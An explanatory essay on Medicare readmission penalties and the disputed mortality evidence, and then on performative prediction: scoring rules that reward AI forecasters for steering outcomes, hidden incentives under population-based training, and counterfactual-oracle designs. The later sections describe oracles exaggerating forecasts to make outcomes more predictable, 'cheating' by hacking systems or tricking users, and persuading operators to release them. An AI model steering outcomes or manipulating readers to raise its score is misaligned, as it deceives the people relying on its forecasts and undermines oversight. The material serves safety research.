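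Counting emergency visits can reverse the trend. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, cite a 2019 analysis in which total returns for the penalised conditions rose when emergency visits were counted along with observation stays and readmissions. Recent figures suggest that leaving out emergency visits misses more returns than leaving out observation stays. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, examined 11,633 returns to a Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Inpatient readmissions made up 72.7 per cent, emergency visits 19.8 per cent and observation stays 7.5 per cent. Other hospitals may have a different mix, and the study did not track changes from year to year.

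Hospitals could reasonably object to a penalty based on all returns. As Sheehy and colleagues note, Medicare would treat an observation stay as an admission when calculating the fine, but not when paying the bill. They suggest that abolishing the distinction would be better, but think this unlikely.

A broader count would not fix the adjustment for illness either. Healthier people have tended to choose Medicare Advantage. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, published in January 2026, explains that the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker in ways their recorded diagnoses don't capture. Gavin reports in *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, study finds* that hospitals in areas with high Medicare Advantage enrolment have faced inflated penalties as a result. CMS's decision to count Medicare Advantage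 patients from fiscal 2027 should reduce this distortion.

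## The dispute over deaths after the readmission penalties

A hospital can lower its readmission count by billing a return visit as observation, and the patient may still get the same treatment as before. Refusing a bed to someone who needs one lowers the count by the same amount but could kill them. Several research teams have searched Medicare's records for deaths from such refusals and reached opposite conclusions.

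### Why death competes with readmission

A patient who dies at home a week after discharge can't be readmitted during the rest of the 30-day window. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients relapse in that window. If all 20 return to hospital, the readmission rate is 20 per cent. If five die before they can return and the other 15 are readmitted, the rate is 15 per cent and the hospital's ratio improves. Statisticians call death a competing risk here because it removes people from the group who could still be readmitted.

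For this reason, Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy (2017), in *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths*, argued that the readmission rate measures how much people use hospitals, not how good the hospitals are. In their figures for heart failure, adjusted readmissions fell by 2.1 percentage points between 2008 and 2014, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose by 1.3 points. Even if every additional death had prevented a readmission, deaths would explain only 1.3 points of the fall. The true share is almost certainly smaller, because some of these patients returned to hospital before they died and others would not have been readmitted had they lived.

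### The evidence that more patients died

In an early warning published in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2017, Ankur Gupta and colleagues studied 115,245 discharges of heart failure patients from 416 hospitals that reported to an American Heart Association registry. According to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), the adjusted share of patients who died within a year rose from 31.3 to 36.3 per cent after the law passed. Deaths within 30 days also rose, but that rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out patients in hospice care, which is for people near the end of life. MedPAC also thought it odd that a penalty for readmissions within 30 days would have a larger effect on deaths within a year than on deaths within 30 days.

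The registry is a weak basis for national conclusions. Hospitals join it voluntarily, and over the nine years of the study it included fewer than three patients per hospital per month, compared with about ten in Medicare's claims. If hospitals changed which patients they reported, the registry's death rate could change without a change in care.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, avoided this problem by using claims for 8.3 million hospital stays. They divided the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They weighted the patients so that each period had a similar mix of ages and recorded illnesses. They then tested whether the death rate rose faster from one period to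 the next than it had between the two periods before the law.

| Change in death rate from the previous period, in points | Last period before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, 30 days from discharge | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia, 30 days from discharge | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack, 30 days from discharge | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
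| Heart failure, 45 days from admission | +0.15 | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| Pneumonia, 45 days from admission | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| Heart attack, 45 days from admission | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Deaths from heart failure and pneumonia after discharge rose by 0.22 to 0.40 percentage points more in each of the later periods than before. IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) reported that Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said the programme may have led to 10,000 additional deaths in five years if it was the cause. Wadhera and colleagues noted that hospitals stood to gain up to 10 or 15 times as much from reducing readmissions as from reducing deaths under Medicare's other payment schemes.

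The increase came mainly from patients who died without returning to hospital. This fits the fear that hospitals were turning people away. But these deaths would also increase if fewer dying patients were readmitted for their last days, which would change where people died without changing the total. Total deaths after discharge rose too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The results are much less alarming when deaths are counted from the day of admission, which includes deaths during the first stay. Among patients with pneumonia or heart attack, deaths did not increase significantly over the earlier trend. Among those with heart failure, deaths rose significantly faster after the law passed, but the increase after penalties began could be due to chance. Wadhera and colleagues concluded that their study could not establish whether the programme was responsible.

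### A rise that began before the law

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, used much the same claims and found no sign of harm. Their data covered about 9.2 million hospital stays from 2006 to 2014. They calculated an adjusted death rate for every month, rather than averaging over 30 months, and fitted a line that could bend in April 2010, just after the law passed, and in October 2012, when penalties began. If the programme was causing deaths, the line should have bent upwards.

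For heart failure, the death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 points a month before the law, by 0.010 points a month between the law and the first penalties, and by 0.006 points a month after that. Neither change in the trend was statistically significant. When the researchers estimated from the data when the trend changed, they found that the rise began in 2007, about three years before the law, but readmissions began to fall sharply in 2010.

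This doesn't prove that the trend in heart failure deaths stayed the same. The monthly rise more than doubled after the law passed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.002 to 0.015 points a month. A change at the top of that range would have raised the average death rate over the next 30 months by about 0.22 points, which matches the effect that Wadhera and colleagues reported for heart failure. The two studies are therefore compatible on heart failure, although one was alarming and the other reassuring. They do conflict on pneumonia, where the top of the corresponding range allows an increase of only 0.03 points.

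Several members of the team develop quality measures under contract to CMS. That is a reason to read the reassuring summary with care, but it doesn't change the monthly figures.

Claims up to 2016 also show that the rise in deaths among heart failure patients was concentrated among those who sought no further hospital care after discharge. About 45 per cent of the patients who died without seeking further hospital care had gone from the hospital into hospice care. Patients treated in an emergency department or under observation, without being readmitted, made up fewer than a tenth of the deaths after discharge, and their death rate did not increase.

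These figures make it unlikely that many people died because emergency doctors sent them home to avoid a penalty. They are less informative about the patients who never came back, because claims record that a patient did not return, but not whether the patient preferred to stay at home or a nurse on a follow-up call advised against coming in.

### Three baselines for the same deaths

Every estimate of extra deaths depends on a guess about what would have happened without the programme. Fonarow and colleagues published their guess year by year, in a table of the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge:

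| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With" the programme | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| "Without" the programme | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

The top row comes from patients' records. The bottom row, which the accompanying graph labels "expected", is a projection, not data from a second group of hospitals. It assumes that death rates would have kept falling as they had in the decade before the programme. The rows already differ in 2009, the year before Congress passed the law, so the programme can't have caused the whole gap.

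The projected fall also looks too steep. Fonarow and colleagues put the earlier decline at 16.4 per cent over a decade. Taking 16.4 per cent off 7.9 gives 6.6, so the projection appears to fit a decade's improvement into six years.

Other baselines give very different answers for 2014. The same article estimated that there were 5,008 more deaths that year than if the rate had stayed at its 2008 level. Scaling that figure to other assumptions gives:

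| Assumption about the rate without the programme | Expected rate in 2014 | Excess, in points | Approximate excess deaths in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as in the bottom row above | 6.6% | 2.6 | 10,000 |
| Stays at its 2008 level | 7.9% | 1.3 | 5,000 |
| Keeps rising as it did from 2008 to 2009 | 9.1% | 0.1 | 400 |

The last line rests on one year's change in rounded figures, so it isn't a better estimate than the others, but it shows that the choice of baseline can make nearly all the excess deaths appear or disappear. There was reason to doubt that the old decline would have continued. *Heterogeneity in national U.S. mortality trends within heart disease subgroups, 2000–2015* found that the long fall in heart disease deaths across the whole population slowed substantially after 2011 and reversed in 2015.

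Averaging over 30-month periods can also make a steady rise look as if it sped up. Suppose the death rate for heart failure was flat until October 2007 and then rose by 0.017 points every month, with no change of pace when the law passed or the penalties began. The second of the four periods would contain the start of the rise, so its average would be only about 0.26 points above the first. Each later period's average would be about 0.51 points above the one before. The actual increases were 0.27, 0.49 and 0.52.

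A steady rise that began in 2007 could therefore look like an acceleration caused by a law passed in 2010. The close match doesn't prove that this happened, because Khera and colleagues found a slower monthly rise after their adjustments. The same explanation also doesn't fit pneumonia well, because the increases for pneumonia kept growing.

### Deaths in hospital and deaths at home

If hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, more deaths will happen after discharge and fewer in hospital, though nobody has died any earlier. A study that counts only deaths after discharge will record this as harm. The unadjusted death rates that Khera and colleagues reported for 2006 and 2014 suggest that the place of death did shift:

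| | In hospital | Within 30 days of discharge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 4.3% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 12.7% → 13.6% |
| Pneumonia | 5.3% → 4.0% | 7.6% → 8.6% | about 13.2% in both years |
| Heart attack | 10.4% → 9.7% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 17.9% → 15.0% |

The first two columns don't add up to the third because each rate covers a slightly different group of patients. The drop in hospital deaths offset the rise in deaths after discharge for pneumonia, but only part of the rise for heart failure. After the researchers adjusted for illness, however, the combined rate fell for all three conditions.

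Wadhera and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and replied that deaths had been moving out of hospitals for years, so the shift could explain their result only if it had sped up just as the programme arrived. For heart failure, the monthly figures show the opposite. The decline in hospital deaths slowed from 0.014 to 0.002 points a month between the law and the first penalties, then resumed. This slowdown is unlikely to be chance, and it may be why heart failure deaths rose faster after the law even when counted from admission. But when Khera and colleagues combined deaths in hospital and after discharge, they found no significant change in the trend at either date.

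### Sicker patients in hospital beds

Hospitals also became more selective about whom they admitted. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016 admissions per Medicare member fell by 14 per cent for heart failure, 11 per cent for pneumonia and 8 per cent for heart attack. Admitting fewer mild cases can raise the death rate among inpatients, just as it can raise the readmission rate, even if everyone's chance of survival stays the same.

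Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with heart failure. Of these, 600 are severely ill and have a 10 per cent chance of dying within 30 days, and the other 400 are milder cases with a 5 per cent chance. In the first year the hospital admits everyone. In a later year it treats 140 of the milder cases under observation instead of admitting them, and they do just as well.

| | Everyone admitted | 140 milder cases under observation |
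|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 1,000 | 860 |
| Deaths among admitted patients | 80 | 73 |
| Death rate among admitted patients | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 80 | 80 |

The statistics now omit the observation patients, of whom seven died and 133 survived. The recorded death rate rises by half a percentage point, which is more than either increase over trend that Wadhera and colleagues found for heart failure. Adjusting for illness would remove this false increase if the records distinguished severe cases from milder ones, but patients with the same diagnoses on their bills can be in very different condition.

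MedPAC looked for other signs that heart failure patients had become sicker. Patients admitted in 2016 had worse risk scores, based on the previous year's diagnoses, than those admitted in 2010. They also spent more time in intensive care and were less likely to go straight home. MedPAC then counted deaths in hospital and in the 30 days after discharge. It found that the raw death rate for heart failure had risen, but the adjusted rate had fallen for all three conditions. It concluded that there was "no compelling evidence" that the policy had raised mortality.

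MedPAC accepted that heavier diagnosis coding might explain part of the fall in adjusted deaths, as it might for readmissions. Its best argument that coding didn't explain all of it came from heart attacks, where doctors have little discretion about whether to admit a patient. If heavier coding alone had made patients look sicker, the raw and adjusted readmission rates for heart attack should have diverged, but they stayed close together after 2010. MedPAC had a stake in the question, since it had recommended readmission penalties to Congress in 2008.

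It also compared hospitals. Those that reduced heart failure readmissions the most tended to reduce deaths slightly more too, with a correlation of 0.066. An earlier study had found the same figure using a different measure of mortality. This counts against the idea that hospitals cut readmissions by letting patients die, but the correlation accounts for less than half of 1 per cent of the variation. Fonarow and colleagues also objected that the penalties put pressure on every hospital. A hospital might divert staff from other work to reducing readmissions and still fail to reduce them, and more of its patients might die as a result. Comparing hospitals by how far their readmissions fell would not detect that harm.

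### Heart attack, pneumonia and heart failure

A more useful comparison is between hospitals that faced strong pressure from the penalties and those that faced little. The economist Atul Gupta made this comparison in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), which is unrelated to the registry study. He used differences in pressure that arose from the policy's rules. His method doesn't require a forecast of the national death rate. He found that hospitals' responses to the penalties accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, a larger share than comparisons of penalised and other conditions suggest. He also found that these responses reduced deaths from heart attack. An earlier draft of the paper put the reduction in deaths within thirty days at 3 per cent. In the published version, better treatment explained about half of the response. The other mechanism he examined was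 a change in which patients hospitals admitted.

Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, tested whether the penalties did more harm to Black patients, who were more likely to use penalised hospitals. For Black and white patients separately, they extended the January 2007 to March 2010 trend in deaths after discharge in a straight line and compared it with the actual rate after the penalties began.

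| Actual minus projected death rate, in points (95% confidence interval) | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −1.52 (−3.02 to −0.02) | +0.13 (−0.30 to 0.55) |
| Pneumonia | −0.48 (−1.57 to 0.61) | +0.05 (−0.27 to 0.38) |
| Heart failure | +0.30 (−0.36 to 0.95) | +0.67 (0.35 to 0.98) |

For heart attack, none of these studies found that the programme increased deaths, and Atul Gupta found that it reduced them. The large improvement among Black patients is consistent with Gupta's finding, though its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

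The penalties probably did not raise deaths from pneumonia. The evidence that they did comes almost entirely from Wadhera and colleagues' count of deaths after discharge. They had one good argument that sicker patients did not cause the increase. Hospitals had begun to record the most severe pneumonia cases as sepsis or respiratory failure, so the remaining pneumonia patients should have been healthier. But the increase disappeared when the researchers counted deaths from the date of admission, and it does not appear in the monthly trends or the projections for Black and white patients.

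The evidence on heart failure is harder to dismiss. Among white patients, deaths after discharge clearly exceeded the projection, and because the baseline began in 2007, a rise that started that year can't easily explain the excess. Kim and colleagues cite another study, by de Lancer Julnes and Choi, of 124,287 heart failure records, which also found higher adjusted mortality once penalties applied. A real acceleration in deaths is therefore plausible, although both results may partly reflect sicker patients.

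Two findings from Huckfeldt and colleagues nevertheless make refused readmissions an unlikely cause of the increase in deaths. Heart failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than among white patients at the same hospitals, yet deaths did not increase more among Black patients. The excess among white patients was also almost as large at hospitals that were not penalized in the first year (0.55 points) as at those that were (0.71). However, the smaller figure could be due to chance, and some hospitals may have avoided the penalty by responding to the threat of it.

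More heart failure patients died soon after leaving hospital, but the increase began before the law. The penalties may have raised the death rate by a few tenths of a percentage point, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did. Medicare's claims don't routinely record the cause of death or what care patients wanted at the end of life, so another study of the same claims is unlikely to settle the question.

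## When scoring for accuracy rewards steering the outcome

Any effect the readmission penalties had on patients came through people's actions. CMS fits its model to past discharges and doesn't score it on what hospitals do next. But if a developer scores an oracle on how accurate its published forecasts turn out to be, each answer can affect its own score.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Clients use such rules to pay human forecasters, and developers use them to train models. Under the most obvious rule, the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration. If rain has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who announces 70 per cent scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who announces 100 per cent scores 0.70.

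Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report scores lower. One example is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error. In the rain example, it gives an average of 0.58 for announcing 70 per cent, 0.50 for announcing 50 per cent and 0.40 for announcing 100 per cent.

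This is because, as in the coin example, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true probability. The forecaster can change only the second part, which is zero when the forecast is honest. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train language models to predict text.

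This argument needs *q* to stay the same whatever the forecaster says. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that a 1956 paper on scoring rules stated this assumption explicitly and that most later work has kept it. If the forecast can change *q*, the forecaster can also gain by making the outcome more certain.

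### A forecast that can start a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run becomes:

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

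The product is zero at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so these are the fixed points. A correct forecast has an expected quadratic score of *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.82 at 10 and 90 per cent and 0.52 at 60 per cent. The score is therefore higher for either of the more certain forecasts than for the uncertain one, but it is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

That comparison covers only the correct forecasts. The same formula gives the score of any other forecast the system might print:

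| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It overstates the probability by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome becomes easier to predict. The scoring rule now favours a run instead of rewarding both outcomes equally, although it takes no account of what happens to the depositors. The bias towards a run comes from the invented curve, in which readers respond more strongly to small changes in the forecast near 90 per cent than near 10 per cent. A mirror-image curve would have favoured a forecast that made a run unlikely.

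### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

The bank run is a typical case. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the response curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts at the extremes, such as exactly 0 or 100 per cent. As with the coin, exaggerating slightly from a fixed point usually raises the score more by changing the outcome than it lowers the score by making the forecast less accurate. A fixed point can be the best forecast only if the gain from influencing the outcome is zero there. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, this requires the forecast to have no influence at that point, or the fixed point to be at exactly 50 per cent.

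They also proved that the error can't exceed the strength of the forecast's influence times the steepness of the honest forecaster's expected score, divided by that score's curvature. The steepness measures how much score the forecaster gains by moving the outcome towards certainty, and the curvature measures how much it loses by misreporting.

Suppose that raising the forecast of a yes-or-no event by one point raises the true probability by at most *s* points. Under the quadratic score, the error in the best-scoring forecast is then at most *s* times the distance between that forecast and 50 per cent. In the coin example, *s* was 0.1 and the best-scoring forecast was 75 per cent, so the limit is 2.5 points, exactly the gap between that forecast and the true probability of 72.5 per cent. The worst possible error is 5 points when *s* is 0.1, and 25 points when *s* is 0.5. When *s* is 0.1,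 the logarithmic score cuts the worst case by more than half, to about 2.2 points.

For yes-or-no events, a client who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can do much better. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scoring rules that make the error as small as the client likes. Under these rules, the expected score has an exponential shape whose curvature is large compared with its steepness everywhere. As a result, accuracy matters enormously for some probabilities and hardly at all for others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near a half. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. A model trained on such a rule might never learn to forecast well where the reward for accuracy is tiny.

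Such a rule also scores some fixed points higher than others. The exponential rule gives the highest score to the fixed point with the highest probability of whichever outcome the client lists first. If the newspaper lists "run" first, the 90 per cent forecast scores highest, and if it lists "no run" first, the 10 per cent forecast does.

This remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. Whatever scoring rule the client chooses, some response curves will make the best-scoring forecast wrong by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. Many important questions have more than two possible outcomes, such as which of several policies a government will adopt.

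Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the size of the errors by generating 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes. They found the best forecast under the quadratic score in the 948 cases where the calculation finished in time. The average error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the five probabilities, was 0.10. This is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Errors greater than 5 to 10 per cent were therefore common, but the response functions were random matrices, not models of how people react to forecasts.

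Boeken and colleagues later extended the negative result to forecasts that give a separate probability for each action people might take in response. Such forecasts can be correct when no single announced probability would be. In their simplified Covid example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of high case numbers exceeds 50 per cent. Distancing prevents high case numbers, which otherwise occur, so any single probability is wrong. A forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right. But even when a correct forecast of this kind exists, the classical scoring rules generally don't give it the best score.

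### What ordinary training gives credit for

These theorems describe the forecast with the highest score. A trained system will produce that forecast only if its training rewards influencing the outcome as well as predicting it accurately, and there is a good argument that ordinary training does not.

Supervised learning adjusts a model by calculating how its error on a recorded outcome would change if the prediction moved slightly. The outcome stays fixed during this calculation. For squared error, the average rate of change is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The full effect of changing a published forecast includes a second term, *s*(1 − 2*p*), where *s* is now the slope of the response curve at *p*. At the bank's 90 per cent fixed point, the first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so a higher forecast would reduce the error. Supervised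 learning never calculates the second term, so it has no tendency to move the forecast away from the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast. They show that several such methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The resulting forecasts are stable but not necessarily optimal, and the methods don't search for the fixed point with the best score. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50 per cent and keeps updating to the observed rate of runs will drift to 10 per cent, while one that starts at 65 per cent will drift to 90 per cent.

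Stuart Armstrong's simulation shows how badly things can turn out when an oracle ignores its own influence. In each round, the oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the result depends partly on that number and partly on chance. The oracle assumes its announcements don't affect the results, so after a random first guess, it always announces the average of the results so far. Armstrong ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds in each.

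The response curve had fixed points at −2 and 4. In 69.3 per cent of the runs the oracle settled at 4, where the results vary so much that the average squared error is 16. The other 30.7 per cent got stuck at the lower limit of −5, with an error of 9. No run settled at −2.5, where the error would have been 0.25, or at the fixed point of −2, where it would have been 1. Small departures from −2 grow, so runs that started above it moved to 4 and runs that started below it moved to −5. Thirty per cent of the possible starting guesses lie below −2, which explains the share of runs that ended at −5.

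Armstrong's oracle moved the world to an outcome that nobody had chosen, but it wasn't choosing announcements for their effect on its error, since its error was lower early in the run than at the end. When Armstrong instead let an oracle try 101 possible announcements and repeat the one with the lowest average error, it settled on 2.5, where he had put a tiny region of zero error to represent cheating, such as hacking the system or tricking its users.

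### Four ways steering could still arise

Hudson (2024) accepts in *Joint Scoring Rules* that developers may never deliberately train a model through the effects of its predictions, but lists four ways the model might come to exploit those effects anyway.

A model might itself search through possible forecasts, comparing their expected scores before it prints one. Armstrong's second oracle does this crudely, by trial and error. A more capable system could instead predict what readers would do after each possible answer. Karnofsky's tool also ranks options before displaying the best one. If the options are forecasts, ranked by how accurate each would be once printed, such a program will choose the 100 per cent forecast in the bank example. Developers could program this search, or a model could develop it during training.

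Selecting between models can also lead to steering, as when a company tries several and keeps the most accurate. Hudson gives the example of economic competition, where customers may move to the firm whose predictions come true without asking why they came true.

The third possibility is that a model is trained only on historical data, so its forecasts could not have influenced the events in that data. A forum post by Rubi and Johannes, written in a training programme for AI safety researchers, explains why this doesn't settle how the model will behave later. A policy of reporting the true probabilities and a policy of reporting whatever will score best give identical answers throughout training, because honesty scores best when the forecast has no influence. They differ only after deployment. Suppose an event would have an 80 per cent chance of happening if the model announced 80 per cent,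 and a 30 per cent chance if it announced 30 per cent. The second policy leads the model to announce 80 per cent, which has the higher expected score, while the first doesn't favour either forecast.

Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect the honest policy. Both policies must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one needs a further calculation that doesn't help during training, so a training process that favours simple solutions should tend to leave it out. But they think an oracle that ignores every effect of its answers is unlikely to arise by default. A model might, for example, learn to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. It could then gain by answering one question in a way that leads people to ask easier ones later.

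Hudson's last possibility is that developers will build powerful models without using gradients. The argument from supervised learning would then not apply to those models.

The objection about credit is therefore right about what a supervised update rewards, but it is little help in predicting how a capable model would behave in an untested situation where it can work out that its answers affect the outcome. Skeptics can fairly reply that any worry about such a situation is speculation about how future models will generalise. The evidence for selection between models is more concrete.

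### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method could make a learner start influencing its own data. They call an incentive "hidden" if influencing the data would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it would not. They kept their tests simple so that a learner that can detect the incentive will almost certainly act on it.

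In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. Each learner still used the same gradient descent and the same measure of error. But in large populations, many learned to make the false prediction that improved their later scores. Failures were more common when selection was more frequent and when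 the population was larger, because a larger population was more likely to include an unusual learner that had begun to influence its data.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The agent's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary training produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

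This happened even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection favors cooperation because of this correlation, even though cooperating lowers the agent's current reward.

The same correlation can also cause errors in Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and involves no selection between learners. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. It can therefore fail to learn that defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. In three of five runs, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

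Krueger and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, a news service. A small neural network chose which type of article to put first and was scored on how accurately it predicted users' clicks. The simulation made users more interested in whatever topic they saw first, and made those who disliked the top article less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. Some of this could be because better predictors have more effect. But among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training changed their users more when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

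Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited its successor. In both simple tests, this brought behaviour close to normal in most settings, but it did not work well in the news simulation. The experiments show that a developer can introduce steering by adding a layer of selection, without changing the objective. They don't show how often this happens outside simulations, where the effect of a prediction may be much harder to detect.

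### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now train language models on the accuracy of their forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative of its Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) used the logarithmic score. Both rules are strictly proper as long as the forecast can't affect the event.

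Most of this training uses events that are already over. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search only for news published before each forecast date. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later events. The paper's mathematical analysis of the training method assumes that the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome. That is reasonable for past events, but it means the results can't show what the model would do if people acted on its forecasts.

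Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, came closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. Each evening, their system collected probabilities from three small language models for events due the next day. A day later, it looked up the outcomes and used the forecasts' Brier scores to update the models. Over eight days, accuracy and calibration generally improved. The forecasts came before the events, but the training loop didn't require anyone to read them, and many of the questions were about things no reader could change, such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas. The study measured the quality of the forecasts but not whether they influenced events.

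If people did act on such forecasts, the details of training would matter a lot. These systems use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, whatever the reason. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts about many banks like the one in the example and reinforces those with the best scores. Forecasts of 100 per cent would score 0.892 on average, compared with 0.82 for forecasts of 90 per cent, so training would favour the exaggerated forecasts.

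But Ye's and Han's teams both use a method called GRPO, which samples several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. If the newspaper publishes the 100 per cent forecast, the chance of a run is 94.6 per cent, and an unpublished forecast of 90 per cent scores slightly better (0.894 against 0.892). If it publishes the 90 per cent forecast instead, that forecast still scores better (0.82 against 0.80). A more predictable outcome raises both scores, so comparing them largely removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable. Hudson's proposal to score rival predictors against each other relies on the same principle. The teams chose GRPO for other reasons, and the incentive would return if a developer later selected models by their record on published forecasts.

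Two other recent experiments are relevant to whether language models can take their own influence into account. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, told three frontier models about the theory that forecasts and prices feed back into the markets they describe, then asked them to forecast the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis from anonymised data. The information changed their forecasts in different ways, but the forecasts could not affect prices that were already historical. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the training also changed that behaviour. This change alone doesn't show that the models were making themselves easier to predict.

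Steering would also be hard to recognise from a model's forecasts alone. In the coin and bank examples it appears as exaggeration, but exaggeration has other causes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. Ye and colleagues left out a common step in GRPO, dividing rewards by their spread within the group, which they show can distort the probabilities a model learns to report even when its forecasts have no influence. A model that exaggerates as much about the weather as about bank runs is probably badly trained. Exaggeration only on questions where readers can affect the outcome would be much stronger evidence of steering.

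## Oracle designs that cut the answer off from its score

A forecaster can raise its score by steering the outcome only if somebody reads the forecast before the outcome is settled. Steering is hard to recognise afterwards, so several researchers have tried to prevent it by designing systems that can't improve their scores by influencing readers.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when its answer goes unread. They deliberately assumed the worst about the system. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises its reward, and at least one of the answers it could print would lead someone to release it from confinement. Each question goes through these steps:

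1. A user asks about something that will be measurable later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle computes an answer, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer for good. The chance of this is small, say 1 per cent.
4. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
5. If not, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down, and only then read the answer.

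The order in the last step matters because the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anyone reads its answer, so persuading the reader can't raise the reward. The oracle does earn a score when its answer is hidden, but then nobody reads the answer and it can't persuade anyone.

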